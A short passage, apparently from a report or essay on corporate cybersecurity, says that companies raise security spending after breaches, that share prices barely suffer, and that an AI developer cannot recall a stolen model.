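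Breaches can also change behaviour without any new law. The four companies that Gordon and colleagues studied increased their security spending immediately and substantially after they were attacked, and senior executives often lose their jobs after major breaches. The lasting effect on share prices was usually small, which may be why so many companies wait for a breach before they act. Waiting is riskier for an AI developer because it cannot recall a stolen model.
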